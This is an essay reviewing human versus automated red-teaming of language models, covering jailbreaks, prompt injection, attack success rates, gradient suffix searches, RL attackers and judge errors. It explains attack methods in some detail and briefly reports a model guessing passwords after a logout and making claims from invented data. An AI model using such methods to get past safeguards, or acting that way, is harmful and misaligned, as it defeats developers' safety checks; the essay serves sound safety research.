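# Human and Automated Red-Teaming of AI Models: Which Failures Each Finds

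## What human and automated red teams are, and what counts as a failure

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from the military through cybersecurity to AI. The term has narrowed along the way. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that in most conversations at the DEF CON hacker convention, "AI red-teaming" meant testing a language model by prompting it, although people from cybersecurity still associated the term with breaking into networks. Microsoft's red team uses a broader meaning, and its *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the job as imitating real-world attacks on whole systems, of which the model is one part. The narrow meaning suits a comparison of people with programs because,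 under it, both send text to a model and examine the response.

The comparison between human and automated red-teaming dates from 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write test questions for another. They proposed this as a complement to manual testing, whose cost limits how many failures it can find. Later that year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) had made on Anthropic's models. They said they planned future work comparing the harms that manual and automated methods find. Most published work is now on automated methods. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods, after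 excluding some attacks that involve no written instructions.

### What red teams look for

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse. Ganguli and colleagues informally came across one type, in which they asked the model to play a malevolent character and it produced harmful and offensive text. A universal jailbreak is one attack template that works, with small changes, on many forbidden requests, so developers have more reason to worry about it than about a trick that works once.

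Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source that has no authority over it. It usually affects agents, which are models that read pages or files and use software tools on a user's behalf. The instruction may be harmless, such as forwarding a file, but following it is still a failure because the source had no authority to give it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic distinguishes indirect injection, where the text is in outside data such as a web page, from direct injection, where the person talking to the model tries to get past its security policies.

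Some failures occur without an attack. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card, early users of Claude Opus 5 complained that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on invented data. The company's monitoring also caught an early version of the model guessing passwords after an accidental logout. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI in real use, gives members of the public the task of finding failures that experts may not anticipate, such as those in other languages or cultural settings. A search that starts from a list of forbidden requests is unlikely to find these failures.

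There is no standard definition of which outputs count as failures. The organisers of a red-teaming event at DEF CON 2024 had to write their own, CSET reports. They counted behaviour that significantly violated the model's published description, and because a model's replies vary at random, participants had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce the bad output. Ganguli and colleagues instead left "harmful" undefined and let each crowdworker decide. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations again. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point rating to a yes or no, but people still often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

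### The attackers

Crowdworkers produce attacks in large numbers. Most in Ganguli and colleagues' study came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and typically sent the model one to four messages in each. Experts are skilled at breaking systems or know a dangerous subject well. Bounty hunters attack models for prize money, in competitions or in programmes that a developer runs on its own models. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed gave participants between thirty minutes and two weeks.

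An automated attacker is any program that generates and tests attacks without a person writing each one. Three designs recur:

- An LLM attacker is a language model that someone prompts, or runs as an agent, to write attacks and revise them after seeing replies.
- A gradient attack is a search over tokens, the units of text a language model reads (usually a word or part of a word). It uses the target model's internal derivatives to choose tokens that make a wanted output more likely, and what it arrives at often looks like gibberish.
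- An RL attacker is a language model that learns to attack by reinforcement learning, with reward for attacks that succeed.

These designs need different access to the target model. A gradient attack needs white-box access, meaning the attacker can see the model's internals and compute with them. People normally have black-box access, meaning they see only the model's replies, and this is also enough for LLM and RL attackers. If a developer keeps a model's internals private, an outsider has to build the gradient attack on an open model and hope it transfers to the private one.

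Both people and programs can carry out multi-turn attacks, which spread over several messages of a conversation, and adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to a particular defence. That defence may include a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones.

In automated red-teaming, software writes the individual attacks, but people still influence how it attacks and what it looks for. Shade, an attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan that Anthropic uses in its tests, combines search and reinforcement learning with insights from people. People also shape the instructions that an LLM attacker follows, and Feffer and colleagues measured how much those instructions matter. They kept the attacking model and its method fixed, produced 45 sets of instructions from five real templates, and ran 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks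 succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they spelled out a definition of harm. They conclude that the instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can find. CSET makes a similar point about automation frameworks, whose users must still decide what kinds of flaw to test for.

### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack works, for a stated number of attempts. A test case is usually a goal, such as getting the model to comply with one forbidden request, and many studies count the goal as met if any attempt succeeds.

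That convention makes the number of attempts matter a great deal. Suppose one attempt works with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one works with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and about 63% after a hundred, even though the attack has not improved.

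Real targets follow the formula only loosely. Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks chosen from a public competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred attempts. Given a 4.7% success rate for one attempt, the formula predicts near-certain success within a hundred.

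| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, p = 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Formula, p = 4.7% | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that test cases differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed within a few attempts on easy cases but keep failing on hard ones, so the average success rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts from the average p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the negative logarithm of the average ASR over repeated jailbreak attempts falls as a power of k. For a single prompt with a fixed p, it would fall exponentially, which is much faster. The formula also fails for adaptive attackers because they learn from each failure, so their later attempts are not independent of the earlier ones.

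The success rate per attempt and the success rate per goal can also give different impressions of the same experiment. Anthropic gave the Shade attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts dropped from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Those changes are probably noise, but a reader who saw only one of the two figures would not know that they moved in opposite directions.

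Published comparisons of attack methods have gone wrong on this point. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a study that reported an ASR of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for a well-known gradient attack. Generation Exploitation had drawn 392 replies per request under various settings and kept the best, while the gradient attack got one reply. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests, with no attack, to the model Llama 2 7B fifty times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Repetition alone can therefore put a method near the top of a table even if the method finds no new kind of failure.

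Changing the number of attempts allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One rewrites the request over several rounds and the other wraps it in nested fiction. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the fiction attack, when rewriting had up to 25 replies per request and fiction had one. When both had at most five replies, the fiction attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

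Repeated attempts cost much less with a program than with a person. Researchers could give both the same number of attempts, the same hours or the same budget, and the choice might change which one has the higher attack success rate (ASR). I would not trust a gap in ASR between a human team and an automated attacker without knowing which of these the researchers held equal.

The choice of judge (the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded) can change the result just as much. Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, and in 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the help was. They also read 50 replies from Vicuna themselves and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

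A judge's errors can also affect systems differently. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, but a judge that is right in 80% of cases on each reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. They suspect a similar bias between attack methods, because strings that are not natural language may provoke confused replies that common judges mistake for successes. If so, using the same judge for both would overstate the success of gradient attacks relative to human ones.

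### Three questions that studies merge

Comparisons of human and automated red-teaming often run together who succeeds more often, who finds worse failures, and who finds different ones.

ASR measures how often an attacker succeeds, provided that the attempts and the judge match, but it reveals little about severity. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it merges how far the model complied, how bad the output was and what resources it took to get. An insult and a working set of weapon instructions may each count as one success. Judging severity can also take knowledge that the attacker lacks. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether they could evaluate the answers.

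Two attackers find different failures when the failures differ in kind. An attack strategy is a general type of attack that many individual prompts can share, so a large set of successful prompts may contain very few strategies. Perez and colleagues' most successful RL attacker, for instance, had a high success rate largely because it repeated one pattern of question. Human attackers also repeat themselves. About 50 of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers reused a template that asked for insults beginning with a given letter, which made sense because they were paid by the task.

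The natural measure is coverage, the share of a system's failures, or types of failure, that a method finds. Nobody knows every failure of a general-purpose model, so researchers can only compare what different searches find. For example, Ganguli and colleagues found that their dataset of nearly 39,000 attempts did not include the role-playing attack, which their own staff had found informally.

One confirmed example is often enough for this purpose, because it shows that a method can reach a failure, whatever the method's ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that measures a rate from red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to show that a failure can happen. Finding no examples is much weaker evidence that a method can't reach a failure. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks on their models' ability to write code. The models had trained partly on code,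 but the instructions to the crowdworkers had never suggested trying such attacks.

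## How each kind of attacker searches, and what that search can reach

To find a failure, an attacker has to try an input that triggers it and then notice that something went wrong. People and programs do both differently, so it should be possible to predict some of what each will find before looking at results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that fits both. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the target's responses, selects the candidates worth keeping, updates what it will propose next, and repeats the process. Nasr and colleagues used attacks of this form to fully or substantially break all twelve published defences they tested. The scheme also helps predict what a search will miss.

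| Attacker | Propose | Score | Select | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Write or edit a message | Read the reply, or see the result of an automatic check | Use judgement | Think about what went wrong |
| LLM attacker | Write variants of earlier attempts | Ask a second model to rate the reply | Keep high-scoring attempts, and sometimes varied ones | Put those attempts in the attacker's prompt |
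| Gradient attack | Swap one token in a string | Compute the probability of a chosen reply | Keep the best swap | Continue from the new string |
| RL attacker | Write an attack | Compute a reward | Favour high rewards | Change the attacker's own weights |

### People make few attempts and learn a lot from each

Human attackers write in a language they know, so almost all their attacks are readable. Nasr and colleagues list reframing a request, role-playing and obfuscation as typical moves. These draw on knowledge that has little to do with language models, such as how to persuade someone to do a favour or what an official notice looks like. A chemist can also tell which missing detail would turn a vague answer into a useful one.

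Human attackers learn more from a failed attempt than a numerical score. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants planted text in material that an AI agent would read, then watched the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. A participant who sees that the agent read the planted instruction and found it suspicious can try a better disguise. If the agent ignored the instruction altogether, the attack needs a different change. People may also recognise a failure they were not looking for, which is how Anthropic's staff came across the role-playing attack that their crowdworkers had missed.

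A human attacker has to write every attempt, and Nasr and colleagues note that automated attackers often make orders of magnitude more. This limit matters most for rare failures. Suppose that one in 10,000 ordinary questions triggers a certain bad reply. Someone who sends 200 such questions has a 2% chance of seeing it, while a program that sends 50,000 has a chance of over 99%. With so few attempts, a person has a good chance of finding the failure only by guessing where it is likely to be.

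Incentives also affect where people look. The competition awarded 5,000 points for a successful attack, minus one point for each token it contained. Nasr and colleagues say this scoring rewards innovation, and it may, but it also gives participants a reason to shorten an attack that already works instead of looking for a different kind.

### LLM attackers write readable text in bulk

Like a person, an LLM attacker writes readable text, because it was trained on text that people wrote. It differs from a person mainly in how many attempts it makes and where it starts.

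Perez and colleagues tested a very simple version in 2022. The target was a chatbot that DeepMind had made by giving a hand-written prompt to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted with the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. They sampled 500,000 different questions from it, and a classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive. This attacker had no update step, so the results of earlier questions did not inform later ones.

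A second version put five of the earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples. Each question's chance of being chosen was proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with r = 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the earlier ones.

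Perez and colleagues also had the attacker hold conversations of up to eight messages from each side. Offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on for every method that told the attacker to provoke the chatbot or showed it examples of provocation. So programs could find some conversational failures four years ago, at least in a chatbot far weaker than today's.

Nasr and colleagues' search attack is a more recent example. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a selection of past attempts with the feedback on each, and writes eight new ones. A second model, the critic, comments on what the target did and scores the attempt from 1 to 10. The program files the attempts in a grid by length and diversity and keeps the best in each cell, so it can keep an unusual attack even if a more ordinary one scores higher.

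Nasr and colleagues explain that the critic gives a score because a plain pass or fail would make the procedure close to random search. Every attempt before the first success would get the same zero, so the attacker could not tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A person can often tell by reading the replies, but an LLM attacker relies on its critic and will go wrong wherever the critic misjudges progress.

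What a search finds also depends on where it starts. In Nasr and colleagues' attack, a language model drafted the attacker's instructions and the researchers edited them by hand; the final instructions included tips and rules. *DiveR-CT* (2024) notes that an earlier search of this type needed human-written attacks to fill its first grid. An attacker that starts from known strategies, and was trained on text about many more, will probably spend most of its attempts on variations of them.

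There is some evidence for this. Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker try encodings, different languages, unusual formats and fake system logs, but no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. They say they judged this only "at a glance", and they do not report applying the same test to the human attacks, many of which may also have been familiar.

### Gradient attacks search where people would not

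People and LLM attackers both propose text that makes sense, but a gradient attack can also use text that doesn't. The best-known version, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request that the model would refuse. The program then changes only the suffix.

The objective is to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Let x be the request, s the suffix, and t a compliant opening, which is a short phrase that agrees and restates the request. The program looks for the suffix that minimises

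L(s) = −log p(t | x, s),

where p(t | x, s) is the probability that the model's reply starts with t. To get it, the program multiplies together the probability of each token in t, given all the text before it. A lower L means a more likely opening. The idea is that a model that has started to comply will usually carry on. The opening restates the request because a suffix could otherwise succeed by changing the subject: a model that is asked to tell a joke instead will also agree cheerfully.

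The number of possible suffixes is enormous. With 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

50,000^20 ≈ 10^94

of them. Almost none are readable. As a generous guess, suppose that a writer could continue a sentence sensibly with any of 100 tokens at each position. That gives 100^20 = 10^40 readable suffixes, or one in 10^54.

No program can try them all, or even all the small changes to one suffix. Replacing a single token in a suffix of 20 can be done in about a million ways. Gradients reduce the work. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, so calculus can estimate how L would change if a different token stood at a given position. One calculation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The estimates are rough, because swapping one token for another is a jump and derivatives describe small changes. The program therefore uses them only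 to make a shortlist:

1. At each of the 20 positions, it lists the 256 tokens with the best estimates, for a total of 5,120 possible swaps.
2. It picks 512 of these at random and runs the model on each one to compute L exactly.
3. It makes the swap with the lowest L and starts again from the new suffix.

Zou and colleagues repeated this 500 times, which comes to 256,000 runs of the model for a single suffix.

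The loss L doesn't favour readable text, and readable suffixes are a tiny fraction of all possible suffixes, so the search nearly always ends on one that looks like gibberish. A person would be very unlikely to type it. Gradient attacks can therefore reach failures that people can't, but only of one kind. Someone has to supply the forbidden request and the opening of a compliant reply, and the program only finds a way past the refusal, so it won't discover harms that nobody listed.

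The same program can look for a universal jailbreak by adding up the losses for many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, and it worked on 84% of 100 other requests.

The search needs white-box access because the derivatives pass through the model's internal weights and the exact value of L depends on token probabilities. Zou and colleagues got around this by optimising suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then trying them on private ones. They counted a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. On 388 new requests, the success rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for PaLM 2, 47.9% for the first Claude, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. They allowed eight tries per suffix on PaLM 2, so that figure is not quite comparable.

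Transfer seems to depend partly on how closely the models are related. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack did so well on OpenAI's models partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Transfer also depends on when the search stops. The success rate on private models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then fell, even though L kept decreasing on the open models. By then the suffix probably relied on quirks of the open models that the private ones did not share.

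A further test shows how keeping the request fixed limits the search. Some requests still failed on GPT-3.5 with the suffix attached, so one of the researchers reworded them, with a limit of 30 seconds each, and nearly all of them then worked. A person working at that pace would need more than 2,000 hours to make as many attempts as one run of the gradient search, but could change the request, which the program could not.

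All these targets date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The method has also become less competitive with attacks that write ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and used one against only a single defence.

### RL attackers tend to repeat what works

An RL attacker writes readable text like an LLM attacker, but its weights change as it learns which attacks succeed. In training, it writes an attack, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. That score is the reward, and attacks with high rewards become more likely.

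This leads easily to mode collapse, in which the attacker repeats one attack that works. The reason is in the objective. If the attacker writes attack x with probability π(x), and x earns an average reward r(x), then its expected reward is

π(x₁) r(x₁) + π(x₂) r(x₂) + …

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the reward of the best single attack. The attacker reaches that maximum by writing the best attack every time. Finding a second attack that works almost as well does not raise the average, although a developer would want to know about it.

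In an early example from 2022, Perez and colleagues started from the question-writing version of Gopher, trained it further on the questions that had already drawn offensive replies, and then applied reinforcement learning. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is again the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99, so it was highest for replies that the classifier rated as almost certainly offensive.

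To hold off mode collapse, they added a penalty for drifting from normal text. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, to compare the attacker's choice of next token with that of the model it started from. The loss to minimise was

α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss).

Lowering α lets the attacker move further from its original, varied writing to increase its reward. With α at 0.3, the lowest value tested, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, compared with 3.7% before training. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible drew offensive replies, so training led the attacker to repeat that question.

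With α at 0.4, the attacker's questions were about as varied and effective as 2,598 questions that paid people had written for an earlier project, the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. The people were more inclined to provoke the chatbot with abuse. About 36% of their questions were offensive, compared with at most 19% for the RL attackers and 2.3% for the untrained one. The programs more often got a bad reply to a harmless question than the people did.

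The content also differed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies to the automated questions, and 37 of them did not appear in the human dataset. They take this as evidence that automated red-teaming finds failures that people miss. I think the evidence is weaker than that, because the human attackers were not attacking this chatbot and the automated run was far larger. The count also doesn't show how many of the human findings the program missed.

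Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) also ran into mode collapse in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, when they trained an attacker to make GPT-3 produce false statements. Without a reward for variety, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. In a similar experiment with an older model, GPT-2, the collapsed attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of two words, and none of the prompts worked.

The most developed early remedy came from OpenAI, where Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the task in two. First they collected a wide range of goals, either by asking a language model for them or by taking them from a dataset of attacks that people had written. Then they trained an attacker to pursue a given goal several times in a row, with a reward for making each attempt unlike the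 last ones. The total reward was a product:

R = R(success) × R(example) × R(difference) × R(length).

The success term measures whether the attack achieved its goal. The example term applies to the first attempt and rewards staying close to a sample attack for that goal, which keeps attacks for different goals distinct. The difference term applies to later attempts and equals 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. Similarity is calculated after removing the part of each attack's numerical representation that encodes the goal, so it mostly reflects style. The length term discourages padding, because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text. Since the terms are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another.

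They tested attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 on GPT-4 Turbo. In the results for jailbreaks, a higher diversity score means less similar attacks:

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted once, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain RL | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RL with an earlier novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

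The full method produces much more varied attacks but succeeds somewhat less often. Success here means that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the specific goal, the versions trained over several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, because it was easier to get an objectionable reply than the one requested. In a separate test on prompt injection, where meeting the goal was the only measure of success, the full method succeeded 35% of the time, which is better evidence that rewards for variety can work.

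Variety is hard to measure. Beutel and colleagues note that attacks produced with the earlier novelty reward scored as fairly diverse but looked much the same to a human reader. *DiveR-CT* reports that rewards for differing from past attacks help at first but weaken as training goes on. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), likewise finds that existing attackers have trouble even when their training objective includes explicit terms for novelty. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which introduced Beutel and colleagues' work, says that automated attackers in general often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that do not work.

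RL attackers have changed since then. The one Nasr and colleagues built in 2025 reads the target's response and its own score, reflects on them, and tries again, up to five times in a session. It runs 32 sessions on each test case, and training updates its weights across sessions. It also sees the methods section of the paper that describes the defence. Against one defence, which hides a secret test in the input, its first attempts were simple and failed. Midway through training it found a few attacks that partly worked, then refined them into one specific to that defence's mechanism. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues print are ordinary prose, some of it presented as fiction or as a message from the system.

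This attacker behaves much more like a person studying a defence than Perez and colleagues' attacker did. It had an advantage over most people, though, because its score for several defences used the target's token probabilities, which ordinary users do not see. Many attackers now mix designs, as Gray Swan's Shade does. The label "RL attacker" is therefore less informative about how a system searches than it was in 2022.

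### The judge limits what a program can find

All the automated attackers need something to score their attempts, and they can find only the failures it recognises. In Perez and colleagues' experiments, a person had to think of each failure before the program could look for it. In their main experiment, they used a classifier for offensive language to judge the replies. When they later checked the replies to the same 500,000 questions for runs of 13 words copied from the training data, they found 1,709 that leaked training text. The classifier could not detect these leaks because it judged only offensiveness. In another test, they asked 100,000 questions about phone numbers and searched the replies for anything in the format of one, finding 3,206 matches.

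A judge can also be wrong about the failures it does cover. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a very crude judge, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of the phrases on a list that includes "I cannot", "unethical" and "illegal". This rule misses a reply that gives dangerous instructions and adds that they are illegal, and it counts a nonsense reply as a successful attack. The first error hides real failures from the search. The second is worse for an attacker that learns, because the attacker will look for more prompts that produce nonsense.

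An attacker can raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they tested a defence called StruQ. Their RL attacker had to make the target output a particular phrase, and it learned that repeating a string many times made the target likely to echo it. This raised the score but showed only that language models tend to repeat things, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may be finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target, which they call an open problem.

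Casper and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by involving people in defining failure. They first explore what the target produces by sampling widely from it. They then establish what counts as a failure by having people label the samples and training a classifier on the labels. Finally, they exploit the target with an RL attacker that uses the classifier as its judge.

To study false statements by GPT-3, researchers had people label 20,000 sentences the model had generated. After reading samples, the researchers added a third label, "neither", to "true" and "false", because many sentences were opinions or too obscure for most people to judge. Two people labelled each sentence, and they agreed 60.5% of the time.

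They compared this judge with one trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims. The second judge classified 95% of the statements the attacker drew out as false, but when the researchers read them, they found mostly toxic or violent text that was neither true nor false. The judge had only two labels, and the attacker had found text that it reliably mislabeled as false. A judge trained on ChatGPT's labels made a similar mistake. With the judge trained on human labels, the attacker moved towards American politics and drew out statements that resembled political misinformation, 74% of which the judge classified as false.

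This is good evidence that a ready-made judge can mislead a search, and weaker evidence that human labels solve the problem. The 74% comes from the same judge the attacker had trained against, which correctly identified only 44% of false statements in a separate check. Several of the examples Casper and colleagues print are too garbled to be true or false. The judge trained on human labels was probably harder to exploit, but the attacker may still have exploited it somewhat.

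They also object more generally that if a program can reliably recognise a failure, a developer could use the same program to filter it out, and automated red-teaming would add little. I think this goes too far. Filters make mistakes and attackers can get around them. Perez and colleagues also used their findings to suggest changes to the chatbot's training data and prompt, which a filter alone would not have revealed. But the objection does suggest that automated search adds most when the judge is too slow or too expensive to run on every reply, or when nobody knows which inputs cause the failures.

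Human red teams need judges too, and those judges also make mistakes. The automatic check in Nasr and colleagues' competition was sometimes wrong, but participants could appeal to a human judge. By contrast, an undeserved reward only trains an RL attacker to repeat what earned it.

### Predictions

If an attacker's search method largely determines what it finds, several patterns should appear in experiments, competitions and developers' records. These predictions apply to the usual designs, but researchers can change any step. For example, Beutel and colleagues mention earlier gradient attacks that included an added term for natural-sounding text.

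1. Unreadable attacks should come almost entirely from gradient attacks and other searches over tokens. Attacks by LLM and RL attackers should look much like human ones. In that case, the common claim about people and machines is really a claim about one type of machine.
2. Skilled people should do better than programs when both have only a few attempts, and programs should catch up as the number grows. They should catch up more slowly where the target gives them nothing but a pass or fail.
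3. People should find more of the failures that nobody had listed in advance, especially where it takes local or specialist knowledge to see that a reply is bad. Programs should start finding the same failures once someone has written a judge for them.
4. RL attackers should have high success rates and use few strategies, unless their reward includes variety. Their attacks should also be closely fitted to the target or defence they trained against, and so lose some of their force elsewhere.
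5. When people check reported successes, more of the automated ones should turn out to be mistakes by the judge, because programs optimise against the judge and people mostly do not.
6. Programs should produce many new versions of known strategies, and new strategies should mostly come from people first. This is the least certain of the six. It rests on attackers from 2025 and earlier, and a more capable language model may be able to invent strategies that those could not. Even a few clear cases of a program getting there first would count heavily against it.

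## Experiments that set people and standard automated attacks against the same defences

When people and programs attack different models, a gap between their results may only reflect differences between the models. Two studies avoided this problem by testing both against the same defences. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared professional red-teamers with six published automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, using stronger automated attackers and a public competition. People had higher success rates in both studies, but they also had advantages that have little to do with being human.

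### Professional red-teamers against six automated attacks

Li and colleagues worked from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. They took 240 requests, leaving out those about copyright, and tried to get answers from four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model:

- RR alters the model's internal activity so that harmful content derails it. In practice, the model starts writing gibberish.
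- CYGNET, a closed product from Gray Swan, uses a similar mechanism. Its chat version ends the conversation when it detects harmful content.
- LAT, short for latent adversarial training, trains the model to refuse even while something disturbs its internal activity.
- DERTA trains the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start.

The red-teamers were experienced, and the vast majority had tested at least three leading language models before their release. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They worked in a chat window where they could choose between three levels of randomness but couldn't see the model's internals or token probabilities. Each person had 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages.

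Up to three people tried each request. If the first got only a partial answer, a second tried without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer then checked any full success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried. A difficult request could therefore get up to 90 minutes of skilled work.

The six automated attacks ran with their default settings. Two were gradient attacks, GCG (Zou and colleagues' suffix search) and the older AutoPrompt, and these had white-box access, which the people did not have. PAIR uses an LLM as the attacker. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN produce variations on existing jailbreak templates, and Zero-Shot is the simplest of Perez and colleagues' 2022 methods.

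Li and colleagues also calculated a combined score, which counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks broke it.

| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | All six combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% (PAIR) | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% (PAIR) | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% (GCG) | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

People beat the automated attacks' combined score by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on the three open defences. The CYGNET comparison is less reliable because its automated figures come from the developers' own paper, which covered only some of the six attacks and may have used a different system prompt.

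Automated scores also poorly predicted how well a defence would withstand human attacks. RR and LAT look almost equally strong in the last column, but people broke LAT far more often than RR. CYGNET had the best automated score of all, yet people broke it more often than they broke RR. Li and colleagues also report that some requests, such as those for harassment or bullying, were harder for the automated attacks than for people.

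The DERTA row shows how much pooling can raise a score. No single attack broke more than 35% of the requests, but together they broke 68.3%, so different attacks must have succeeded on different requests. The human figure is also partly pooled, since a second or third person sometimes tried the same request.

Differences in judging do not explain the gap. For automated attacks, GPT-4o flagged replies as harmful and a person then reviewed them. For human attacks, the red-teamer and a reviewer both had to approve the result before GPT-4o checked it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that people had approved, depending on the defence, and those did not count.

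The automated figures may be too high. GPT-4o flagged 464 replies to automated attacks as harmful, but Li and colleagues note that it often accepted partial or irrelevant answers, which human reviewers then had to weed out. The successes they list for the individual attacks on RR, LAT and DERTA also add up to 464, which suggests that the published rates predate the human review. If so, the real gap between human and automated attacks is wider.

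A second experiment tested unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method, RMU, to the same Llama model, then had people and automated attacks try to recover answers to 43 questions about biology with possible military or terrorist uses. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and found it hard to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. People still scored 39.6 points above the best single automated attack and 25.6 above all six combined, but they scored lower than they had against any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that recovering highly technical knowledge may require attackers who know the field.

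### Whether people or conversations made the difference

The study's main weakness is that people could hold a conversation with the target, while all six automated attacks were single-turn. PAIR uses the target's replies to revise its prompt, but it sends each new version in a fresh conversation, so it can't build on earlier turns. The study therefore can't separate the effect of being human from the effect of having several turns.

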